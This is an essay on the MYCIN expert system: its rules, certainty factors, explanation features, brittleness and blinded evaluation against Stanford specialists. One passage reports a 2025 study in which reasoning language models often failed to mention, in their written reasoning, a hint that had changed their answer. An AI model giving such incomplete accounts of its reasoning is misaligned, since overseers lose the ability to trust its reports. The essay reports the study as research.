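# Bruce Buchanan on what expert systems teach about trustworthy and accountable AI

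## Buchanan, MYCIN and the narrow range of what it knew

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist-level advice on a narrow problem by reasoning from knowledge that human experts have supplied. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, several at Stanford University. MYCIN, the best known of the Stanford medical programs, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. Outside specialists rated its advice about as highly as that of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, but no hospital ever used it routinely. In 1984 its builders published a long book about the project, including what went wrong.

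Bruce Buchanan edited that book with Edward Shortliffe, a physician and computer scientist. Buchanan, whose doctorate was in philosophy, came to Stanford in 1966 and worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from the fragments they leave in a mass spectrometer. He later moved to the University of Pittsburgh. The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, traces MYCIN to talks between Buchanan, Shortliffe and Stanley Cohen, then chief of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school. Cohen and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, supplied the medical knowledge. Buchanan and a colleague, Cordell Green, supplied ideas from artificial intelligence, and Shortliffe turned these contributions into a working program and a dissertation. They first planned a monitor that would warn of unsuitable prescriptions. That would have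 meant linking three hospital computers, and the monitor would have needed an expert's knowledge of antibiotics anyway, so they built a consultation program that a doctor could use from a terminal.

### What Buchanan meant by an expert system

Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, set expert systems apart from other AI programs by their utility, performance and transparency. Utility means that somebody needs the problem solved, which is true of working out a molecular structure but not of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. He thought this criterion the least important of the three and perhaps only a personal bias. High performance, the hallmark of expert systems, depends on the specialized knowledge that separates experts from novices, much of which nobody has written down. Transparency means that people who know the problem can follow how the program got its answer, even if no expert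 would have reasoned the same way. A statistical program can perform very well and still fall short on transparency, because in Buchanan's view a user learns little from going back over the algebra of Bayes' theorem.

The 1984 definition of an expert system in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* keeps performance and understandability but replaces utility with flexibility, meaning that the system should take in new knowledge easily.

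Buchanan's 1981 report also has a table describing the systems of the day. He noted there that they had little knowledge of their own scope and limitations, and added Socrates' remark that a mark of wisdom is knowing when not to claim expertise. He returned to this theme in a 2006 award lecture, citing Plato's account of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person can give reasons for it. He also stressed that what people know about real problems is often approximate, incomplete or wrong, and that it is dangerous to promise a program for a problem that no person can solve.

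### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base, which held rules and facts about infections, and an inference engine, a separate program that reasoned with them. Shortliffe's original version had 200 rules, which grew to about 450 by the end, along with roughly a thousand other facts in tables.

A rule is an if-then statement. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe gives an example about an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The rule carries the number 0.8.

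The program applied such rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a question and working back through the rules to the data needed to answer it. Suppose the question was which family an organism belonged to. MYCIN indexed its rules by the items they could help determine, so it went straight to the relevant ones, including the rule above. It then treated each condition in that rule as a new question. If other rules bore on that question, the program tried them in the same way, and if the answer was a laboratory result, it asked the doctor. Once the conditions held, the program recorded the conclusion with its number and returned to the step that had required the family. The doctor could ask why the program needed a given fact.

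The method kept the dialogue to the point, since the program requested a fact only when some rule depended on it. The program could still look foolish, because it might work through several of a rule's conditions before reaching one about pregnancy and finding that the patient was a man. The group dealt with this by adding rules that ran forward as soon as a fact arrived, including one that concluded that a male patient was not pregnant.

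MYCIN searched a fixed list of organisms and could never name one that was not on it. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, give the list's length as 120 organisms. Rules tied only 25 of them directly to evidence, and the program reached the others through tables or the results of earlier cultures. A doctor often has to treat for several organisms at once, and if the program covers for six, there are on the order of a billion possible combinations. MYCIN avoided generating them all by gathering evidence for and against individual organisms and deciding at the end which to keep.

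### The numbers on the rules

The 0.8 on the rule above is a certainty factor, the number MYCIN attached to a rule or conclusion to express how strongly the evidence supports it. The scale ran from −1 to +1. For evidence in favor of a hypothesis, the number approximates

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) its probability afterwards. The top line is how far the probability rose and the bottom line is how far it could have risen. If a finding takes the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6, the rise is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, and the certainty factor is 0.5. A finding that takes it from 0.8 to 0.9 also gets 0.5. So the number on a rule measures how much a finding should move a doctor, and by itself it does not tell anyone how likely the disease is. In practice the doctors did not calculate it. The builders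 asked them how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the premises were true.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). The second rule reduced the doubt left by the first by the fraction y, and the order of the rules made no difference. For example, for a child between two months and a year old with meningitis, one of MYCIN's rules gave the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* a factor of 0.4, and another, which applied if the infection was bacterial, gave it 0.75. If both applied in full, the combined factor would be 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.85.

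The scheme worked less well with small numbers. The program ignored any hypothesis with a combined score of 0.2 or less. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, so it dropped an organism supported only by those two, while a third rule at 0.1 would have raised the score to 0.27 and kept the organism in consideration. Twenty rules at 0.2 combine to about 0.99, which looks like near certainty even though each piece of evidence is weak. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that the scheme works only when fairly few rules apply at any point, because otherwise every hypothesis rises to 0.99 and the differences between them vanish.

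The 0.2 cut-off had no theoretical basis. The group chose it to shorten consultations for the doctor, since without it the program would have asked a string of questions to follow up very unlikely possibilities. But the people writing rules sometimes set their certainty factors with the cut-off in mind, so it came to affect which organisms the program considered.

MYCIN could also double-count evidence. The combining formula treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence, but a high fever and a high white cell count, for example, both reflect how severe an infection is. The builders had deliberately included overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a diagnosis if one test result was missing. When all the results were present, nothing in the program prevented double counting. The rule writers had to compensate by hand, either putting related findings into one rule or lowering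 the numbers, a solution Buchanan and Shortliffe call "not entirely satisfactory."

Looking back, Buchanan and Shortliffe thought it better to read MYCIN's certainty factors as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion. When MYCIN recommended treatment for streptococcus, its certainty factor already combined how likely streptococcus was with how bad it would be to leave it untreated. In theory these should be separate, with a probability for each disease and a measure of how bad each outcome would be, but the experts were unwilling or unable to supply that many figures. Buchanan and Shortliffe also conceded that their attempt to justify the numbers from probability theory had been flawed, which left certainty factors as a set of working rules for combining uncertainty with the stakes.

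The program did well partly because the exact values hardly mattered. When the group varied the numbers, the program's decisions changed little. Experts needed only four or five grades of strength, and a rule writer who hesitated between 0.7 and 0.8 could pick either. This is reassuring about the advice, since a doctor's rough guess at a number would seldom change the treatment. But if a much coarser scale would have led to the same drugs, good drug choices are poor evidence that the formula's arithmetic was right. Buchanan and Shortliffe themselves trusted the formula only to sort hypotheses into broad groups (high, medium, low, none) and warned against taking the ranking within a group precisely.

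### Choosing a problem that would fit

Rough sorting was enough for the problem the group had picked. In the first day or two of a severe infection, the evidence rarely points to a single organism, so doctors treat for both the likely organisms and the dangerous ones. Several answers are acceptable, and a program can reach one without ranking its candidates exactly.

Buchanan and Shortliffe turned this experience into criteria for a suitable problem:

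- The answers come from a list that the builders can write down in advance.
- The program looks once at a snapshot of data and does not have to follow a situation as it changes.
- The vocabulary is closed. It covers the whole problem and is still reasonably small.
- The scope is narrow enough for people to build and refine the knowledge base in a reasonable time.
- The problem is hard enough that practitioners turn to textbooks or experts, and the experts themselves need time to think, though not dozens of hours.

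They had tested some of this by removing MYCIN's medical knowledge and reusing the empty shell, which they called EMYCIN. With new rules, it handled lung function tests and advised structural engineers, but it did badly on tasks that were structured differently. Even within MYCIN, choosing a combination of drugs required special procedures, because weighing many constraints against one another did not fit the rule format. The first reason they give for why MYCIN worked so well is that they had chosen its task carefully to make success more likely.

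Expert systems were also narrow because their knowledge bases took so much labor to build. Buchanan cites an estimate by the British researcher Donald Michie that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week once people had found and corrected the errors, and he put MYCIN's pace in the same range. The major exception was INTERNIST, a diagnostic program that covered about 500 diseases, or some 30 percent of internal medicine. A senior internist and several colleagues spent more than ten years building it, and they achieved that breadth by keeping the knowledge of each disease fairly shallow.

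The criteria support the modest claim that a few hundred hand-written rules can match specialists on a problem of this kind. They give no reason to expect the same result on slightly different problems, and MYCIN's builders did not claim otherwise.

### Just outside the range

A consultation from April 1981 shows how easily a case could fall outside what MYCIN knew. Shortliffe ran the program on the case of a four-month-old baby with suspected meningitis. After 42 questions, it rated a virus the most likely cause and recommended giving no antibiotics for the moment and repeating the lumbar puncture within 8 to 24 hours. The hospital's doctors had already started antibiotics. In *what MYCIN says*, a covering message to a colleague, Shortliffe (1981) explained that they were as worried about a urinary tract infection as about the mild abnormalities in the spinal fluid, and that MYCIN had no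 knowledge of infections at other sites. Its advice was defensible as an answer about meningitis, but the baby might have had something else as well, and it took Shortliffe's note to explain why the doctors had acted differently.

In that case the data were sound, but MYCIN lacked the relevant knowledge. It could also accept data that made no sense. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had invented LISP, the language MYCIN was written in, told the program that a culture from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, and MYCIN accepted it. Buchanan and Shortliffe report this in a footnote and say that McCarthy did it maliciously, but they add that people without medical training, including one of themselves, had caused similar errors out of ignorance. They knew of no safeguard against either malice or ignorance. The design assumed a cooperative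 user who knew some medicine.

This is the brittleness that critics of expert systems had in mind, the tendency to fail badly and without warning just outside the problems a program was built for. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which is the fact any person would use to reject the amniotic fluid. But the rule served only to settle whether a patient was pregnant, and evidently nothing connected that answer to the list of places a culture could come from. McCarthy (1983) made the general case in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He wrote that human-level common sense includes certain facts about the world and certain abilities to reason with them, and that hardly any expert systems had much of it. He attributed this to the way rules represent facts. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one,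 or to work out why the dog barked, but a rule of MYCIN's type, he wrote, contains a fact only as part of one specific procedure.

McCarthy's medical example was cholera. If a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of the disease long before then. McCarthy granted that a physician would know to treat the diarrhea too. He also accepted that many programs are useful without common sense.

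In *Expert Systems*, a chapter about NASA's planned space station, Buchanan argued that a consultation program can make strong assumptions about who is using it, so the user can supply some of the common sense the program lacks. In the 2006 lecture, he recalled another of McCarthy's complaints, that MYCIN did not know that dead people do not need antibiotics. He replied that doctors and nurses could be presumed to notice when a patient was dead.

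The two men's views were closer than this exchange suggests. In his April 1983 abstract *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy wrote that until programs have some general common sense, a human will have to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. Buchanan was content to rely on that human. This is reasonable for dead patients and for cholera, where the gap is obvious to any doctor. It is weaker when people use the program because they are not experts. A doctor who needs advice on meningitis may struggle to notice that a case falls outside what the rules cover, and the program gives no warning.

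A few years later, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), three researchers at Xerox, identified this problem in *Expert Systems*. They used MYCIN as their example of a "shallow" system, one with short chains of reasoning and no model of how diseases produce symptoms or how treatment cures them. They still thought shallow systems were the most effective kind then available for most applications, but complained that the knowledge bases often do not specify the limits of the knowledge in them. They wanted builders to work out with the expert where a system's knowledge stops applying, and they advised against problems that depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit." Buchanan asked for something similar in the space station chapter. He wrote that people whose lives depend on many such systems need to know the scope and limits of each one, or need tools for finding out.

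Only part of this carries over to today's general-purpose language models. They learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they pick up facts about men and pregnancy along with the medicine, and the amniotic fluid mistake is no longer the typical one to worry about. The point about unstated limits carries over better. MYCIN's builders could count their rules and read through the list of 120 organisms, and Shortliffe, who knew what the rules covered, could explain why the program had not considered the baby's possible urinary infection. A general-purpose model has no such list and accepts questions on almost any subject, so its users have to find the limits of its competence by testing it.

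## How MYCIN explained its reasoning, and where the explanations fell short

Doctors could interrupt a consultation with MYCIN to ask why it had asked for a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. This let them learn the reasons for its advice without reading its rules. The feature began as a debugging tool, and writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, still cite MYCIN for it.

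### From a debugging command to a research aim

In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book, the MYCIN group wrote that it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original design. They could no longer recall when anyone first suggested it. While building the program, Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule MYCIN was currently working on, to help him find errors. At the weekly research meetings, people noticed that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, a translated rule was the only explanation the program could give.

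At about the same time, Anthony Gorry of MIT published a paper that greatly influenced the group. Gorry's team had built a program that advised on sudden kidney failure using decision analysis, a method of choosing actions by weighing the probabilities and values of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method was useful only after someone had reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice. He was more hopeful about AI techniques and listed the main problems still to solve, including explanation. He wrote that a program should give its reasons in terms a physician can understand and identify the steps and facts it used so that an expert can correct them. He also wrote that users should be able to find out easily what information it contains about a subject.

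Gorry was thinking of the experts who would improve such a program. The Stanford group decided that the doctors who used it would need the same thing. They also admitted that the RULE command fell short of Gorry's standard. Over the next two years, explanation became a major part of their research. Randall Davis, a new member of the project, turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Shortliffe let users type questions in English at the end of a session, and Carlisle Scott and William Clancey later extended this feature.

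### WHY, HOW and WHY NOT

The book's appendix, *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, shows the commands being used on a real case, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated without MYCIN's help. By question 39, the program had concluded that he had bacterial meningitis, and the laboratory had seen no organisms in his spinal fluid. MYCIN then asked whether he was a burn patient.

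When the user typed WHY, MYCIN restated the question as it had interpreted it and replied that the user's answer would help determine which organisms might be causing the infection. It listed the conditions it had already established, then gave the rest of the rule, which was that if the patient had serious burns, there was suggestive evidence (0.5) for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The user typed WHY again, in effect asking why the organisms mattered. The program displayed the rule one level up, which was to choose the best drugs once it had found organisms that needed treatment.

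MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it kept a record of the consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The tree held every question the program had tried to settle, the rules it had tried for each one, and the condition that had stopped any rule that failed. Because MYCIN used backward chaining, every question it asked the user came from a rule, and WHY only had to find that rule in the tree. Repeating WHY moved further up the stack of goals.

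HOW went down the tree, to the evidence. Earlier in the same session, the user asked how MYCIN had established that the infection was bacterial. The program listed seven rules, with the running certainty factor after each. The first rule had brought it to 0.19, and the second, rule 500, had raised it to 0.51. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* prints rule 500 in full. The rule concerns the protein level in the spinal fluid, and for this patient's level of 280 it gives bacterial infection a factor of 0.4. MYCIN's combining formula then gives 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.51, so a reader could check the program's arithmetic. The user also asked how MYCIN knew that the patient was more than ten days old, and it replied that the user had given the patient's age as 34 in answer to question 2.

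Questions about what MYCIN had not concluded took more work to answer, because the history tree contained nothing about rules the program had never tried. Scott and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN searched the conclusions of its rules for any that could have identified streptococcus, and found one, rule 33. It then looked for what had blocked that rule. Rule 33 required a spherical organism, and the program had already established that this one was rod-shaped. MYCIN could read and search its rules this way because the group had written them all with about 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English.

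### Five reasons for explaining, and a problem with two of them

By 1984 the group had five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders have to understand a knowledge base to maintain it, and users have to understand it to use it well. Debugging matters because people build a knowledge base piece by piece. Users who feel they learn from a program are likely to come back to it.

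Before they accept a program, potential users and their managers need convincing that its conclusions are generally reasonable. A doctor may also need persuading that a particular recommendation is right before taking responsibility for it. The group expected that people who had followed the program's reasoning on several test cases, and found it reasonable, would be more likely to trust it on new ones.

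But such trust can extend to bad advice. If a doctor had asked MYCIN for its reasons in the case of the four-month-old baby, the replies would have shown sensible rules about meningitis but nothing about the urinary infection that also worried the hospital's doctors. The explanation would have made the advice more convincing without revealing its main weakness.

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note that telling users that the best physicians in the country supplied a system's knowledge may lead them to adopt the system, but does not teach them where it is weak. They wrote their review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, for the US defense research agency DARPA.

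In a 2025 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. They varied whether the model's answers came with explanations and with sources. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The study did not test doctors judging advice in their own field, so the size of the effect may be different for MYCIN's intended users. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that explanations that make people accept advice also help them catch mistakes, and a survey in which physicians ask for explanations cannot show whether they do.

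On request, MYCIN printed a rule's author, a short written justification and a journal reference. In the sample consultation, the user looked up rule 280, which counts a patient's race, along with travel and test results, as evidence against one type of fungal meningitis. The justification was that some racial groups were more susceptible to another type, and the reference was to a 1976 article in the *American Journal of Medicine*. A doctor who doubted this could look up the article. Earlier, when the user entered WHY after the program asked for the patient's race, it replied only that race was a standard item and might be relevant to finding the organism. The written justifications were stored text that the program could print but did not use in its reasoning.

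### Rules with the causes left out

Clancey discovered how much was missing when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The group had assumed that knowledge good enough for solving cases would be good enough for teaching. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a report from a project Buchanan led as principal investigator, Clancey (1982) wrote that it was "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could accomplish for a student.

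One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. The rule exists because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained the rule but none of this reasoning, so a student could not learn from it why the rule existed.

The missing causes matter for more than teaching. As Clancey pointed out, an expert can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about its justification. This requires knowing the justification as well as the rule. For example, a doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule protects a child's teeth can weigh the damage to the teeth against the danger of an infection that no other available drug will treat.

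In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe describe MYCIN's knowledge as "compiled" and report the failed assumption about teaching as a negative result. Clancey took "compiled" to mean that experts had generally learned to skip causal steps because they stay the same from one patient to the next, not that they had worked through the steps and then deleted them. When his group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or they answered slowly and tentatively.

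The HOW display for the man with meningitis had the same gap. It showed that rule 500 had raised the certainty of a bacterial infection to 0.51. An expert explained the rule to Clancey's group by saying that low protein suggested a virus and high protein suggested bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis, because an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. MYCIN could not give this explanation, which makes a table of numbers easy to remember.

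The rules also left the program's strategy unstated. One rule checked that the patient was at least 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank, but the rule did not record this purpose. Other rules established meningitis first and bacterial meningitis second, moving from the general to the specific as a doctor would, but MYCIN could not explain that order either. When several rules bore on the same question, the program tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason why it asked one thing before another.

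Adding the causes would not have been simple, because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. The one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept, such as the idea that a drug should not have undesirable effects on the body. How far an explanation should go therefore depends on what the listener knows.

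Clancey also doubted that a program should diagnose by working through causes. Doctors often cannot observe how bacteria traveled through the body, so they infer the route after making the diagnosis. In ordinary cases, it is more efficient to go directly from symptoms to disease. Causal reasoning is more useful for checking that everything fits or for handling unusual cases. His argument suggests that a program may need one body of knowledge to reach answers and another to justify them.

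### What NEOMYCIN changed

Clancey and Letsinger (1981) described NEOMYCIN, a successor that stored separately several kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had mixed together. It had a hierarchy of diseases, causal links, and everyday facts like the one about children and alcohol. It also had strategy rules that contained no medical knowledge. Under one of them, if two candidate diseases differed in some feature, the program would ask a question to tell them apart.

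MYCIN relied on the doctor to suspect meningitis in the first place, a skill that is a large part of what a student has to learn. NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache and fever, and it could consider causes other than infection.

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives examples of how MYCIN and NEOMYCIN answered when a user asked WHY. When MYCIN asked whether a patient lived in a crowded environment, its explanation was a rule that treated crowding as weak evidence (0.2) for one species of bacterium. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had been in the hospital recently, it explained that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking generally into past medical history, because some useful general questions remained. NEOMYCIN's explanation describes a strategy that a student can apply to other patients,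 whatever the disease.

This made explanations harder to produce. MYCIN had produced them by translating its rules into English, but a translated strategy rule is too abstract to help much, so NEOMYCIN had to fill in the details of the case at hand. How best to do this was still an open research question when the 1984 book came out.

### MYCIN in later writing on explainable AI

Buchanan and Shortliffe described MYCIN's explanation system as minimal. They thought its reasons were only as understandable as its rules, some of which were "rather opaque," and that it did not let a physician see quickly why the program reasoned as it did. Some later accounts make MYCIN sound more transparent. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) calls expert systems "inherently explainable," on the grounds that a program that reasons with rules can list the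 rules it used.

Chari and colleagues add that expert systems' explanations typically ignored the user's context, and the 1984 book supports this point. MYCIN could not distinguish a student's question from a physician's. It also could not follow a dialogue, so users had to state every question in full. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the group reviewed examples of MYCIN's poor answers and found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

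Clancey (2019) told a conference panel that expert systems projects of the 1970s had treated explanation as "an obvious design requirement." This is fair for MYCIN from the mid-1970s onward, when Clancey was working on it, but less so for its early days, at least by the account in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. The book is not entirely consistent on this, since Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote in its last chapter that they had tried "from the start" to provide windows into the program's reasoning. Clancey's larger point was that an explanation feature is not enough unless it is part of the design of the whole work system. He said that adding one to the Boeing 737 Max would not have prevented the crashes.

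Mueller and colleagues, including Clancey, describe some of the early explanations as fairly direct restatements of hand-written rules. But they expect the builders of newer systems to struggle to match even the kinds of explanation that researchers had judged inadequate by the early 1980s.

MYCIN explained its reasoning from a record of its steps. It generated its English from the same rule code it had executed, so when it displayed a rule about burns to explain why it had asked a question, that rule had in fact prompted the question. But the program did not read the code of its inference engine. Programmers built their understanding of the engine into the explanation routines, so changing one without the other could have made the explanations wrong. The record also covered only the program's steps, not the medical reasons for them.

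A language model has no comparable list of rules. It writes out its reasoning the same way it writes its answer, by generating text, and that text can leave out whatever determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages are not a guide to current rates.

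MYCIN could show which rules had led to its recommendation, but it could not describe the damage tetracycline does to young children's teeth, which is why they should not take it. A language model can readily describe that damage, but its account, even if entirely true, does not establish how the model arrived at its advice.

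## Testing the program's advice against human experts

MYCIN's builders formally tested its advice three times, designing the second and third tests to fix problems with the one before. By 1973 they had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia, an infection of the bloodstream, through the program and revised its rules whenever they found a mistake. Cohen and Axline, the project's medical experts, were increasingly impressed. But as the group recalled in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book, they all worried that anecdotal praise was not enough. Critics had already faulted many AI and medical computing projects for relying on it.

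### Two tests with judges who knew

Shortliffe ran the first test for his dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. Each ran one case through the program and then read printouts of the other 14. Their approval rating was just under 75 percent.

The group did not know how to interpret this figure. It seemed low for an expert program, but nobody had scored human specialists for comparison. The judges knew they were rating a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. They also complained that they could not get a sense of a patient from a typescript. Critics objected that all the judges came from the place where the program was built, since prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region.

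For the second test, in the mid-1970s, the group recruited ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford, and paid them a small fee. The judges received copies of 15 patients' charts up to the point where a doctor had to choose treatment. They still knew that the advice came from a computer. Some took more than a year to return their forms. One commented that the computer did not have an adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and that a judge would have to see such a patient to know. The same objection would apply to any human specialist working from a chart. The group had improved the rules considerably since the first test, but overall approval was again about 75 percent.

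In both tests, a majority of the judges approved the advice in roughly three quarters of the cases. The group began to wonder whether anyone could score much higher, given how much experts differed in their views and styles of treatment. To find out, they needed the judges to rate human experts as well.

### The blinded study

The third test was blinded, so the judges did not know which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported the results. Buchanan was one of its nine authors.

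A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or the contents of its meningitis knowledge base picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial, with no more than three viral. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment. They ran an unmodified MYCIN on the summaries and gave the same summaries to five Stanford infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. Together with the treatments the patients had actually received, this gave ten sets of prescriptions.

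Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then acted as judges. For each of the ten cases, they wrote down their own recommendation and rated the prescriptions from all ten prescribers, which came in random order and a standard format. They could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. The judges made 800 ratings in total.

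| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases a majority of judges accepted (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
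| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent, against MYCIN's 65. MYCIN never missed a treatable organism, and neither did three of the faculty members or the hospital's own doctors. Five of the seven misses involved a case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues thought the program did well partly because it always checked for the rare diseases its rules covered. One subtle clue to tuberculosis was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission, and MYCIN checked for such clues every time.

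In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one, four judges also chose penicillin alone, and the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism. In the other two, most judges preferred a combination of drugs.

The study was small, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and the 80 ratings covered only ten patients. The reported significance test (F = 3.29, p < 0.01) compared all ten prescribers at once. It shows that their ratings differed, but the low scores of the student and the resident may account for much of the difference. The article as reprinted in the 1984 book gives no separate test result for MYCIN against the faculty. The data therefore support the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists at this task, but they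 do not establish that it was better.

Everyone worked from the same written summaries, which made the comparison fair. But someone else had already examined the patient and recorded the findings, so the study could not test how well MYCIN would do with a doctor entering data during a real case.

The cases were hard but not randomly selected, although Buchanan and Shortliffe call them "randomly selected, hard cases" in *Major Lessons from This Work*. Yu and colleagues explained that random or consecutive cases might have been too similar to test either the program or the physicians fully. Avoiding random selection was reasonable for comparing prescribers, but it means the 65 percent doesn't estimate how often specialists would accept MYCIN's advice on ordinary patients. Yu and colleagues expected the judges to agree more on routine cases.

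### How much the judges disagreed

Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings in 1979. He treated each prescriber's answer to each case as one item, which gave 100 items with eight ratings each. For 53 items, three to five judges approved, so neither side had a two-thirds majority.

He also calculated how often two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable. The average across all pairs was 0.591, so two specialists would disagree about four times in ten. This is only slightly better than chance, because about 53 percent of the ratings were favorable, and two judges who approved that share of prescriptions at random would agree about half the time.

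Letsinger looked for an explanation that would let the group correct for the disagreement. The disagreement was not concentrated in a few odd cases or prescribers. Some judges were more lenient than others, but this did not predict which pairs disagreed. Signs of different schools of thought were too weak to explain much. A small part of the disagreement was error. In 15 ratings a judge rejected a prescription identical to his own, and in 22 a judge rated identical treatments differently, possibly because the forms also listed doses, which the judges were supposed to ignore.

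Before this study, the group had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any doctor used it on patients. No prescriber in the third test exceeded 70 percent, the rate for both MYCIN and the actual treatment, and no faculty member exceeded 50 percent. When specialists disagree this often, even excellent advice will fail to win a majority in many cases, so the 90 percent target was too high.

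*The Problem of Evaluation* gives a ceiling of 70 to 80 percent for infectious disease faculty, which is higher than any Stanford faculty member scored. The closest match comes from another of Letsinger's calculations, in which he scored the judges' own recommendations by the other judges' ratings. The judges averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than all ten prescribers. They could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own, which may have helped them.

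Specialists still disagree, though some of their disagreements are unimportant. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of cancer specialists answered questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed directly on 65.2 percent of the questions. A senior colleague reviewed the disagreements and found that most were equivalent answers or clinically insignificant differences, and only 8.4 percent were clinically significant. The disagreements over MYCIN are harder to dismiss as unimportant, because those judges could mark a different drug as an acceptable alternative and often chose not to.

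### What counts as the right answer

A gold standard is the accepted correct answer used to judge the answer of a program or test. For a new blood test for liver disease, it might be a biopsy. The MYCIN group saw two possible gold standards for an expert system: what eventually turned out to be true, and what a human expert would conclude from the same information.

They thought the first was often unusable for treatment decisions. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs for the four likeliest bacteria, and the laboratory then finds a rare fifth one that no expert had expected. It would be odd to call the advice wrong. Patients also sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong drugs. So the group counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be mistaken. The drawback is that a program can pass this test while making the same errors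 as the experts who judge it.

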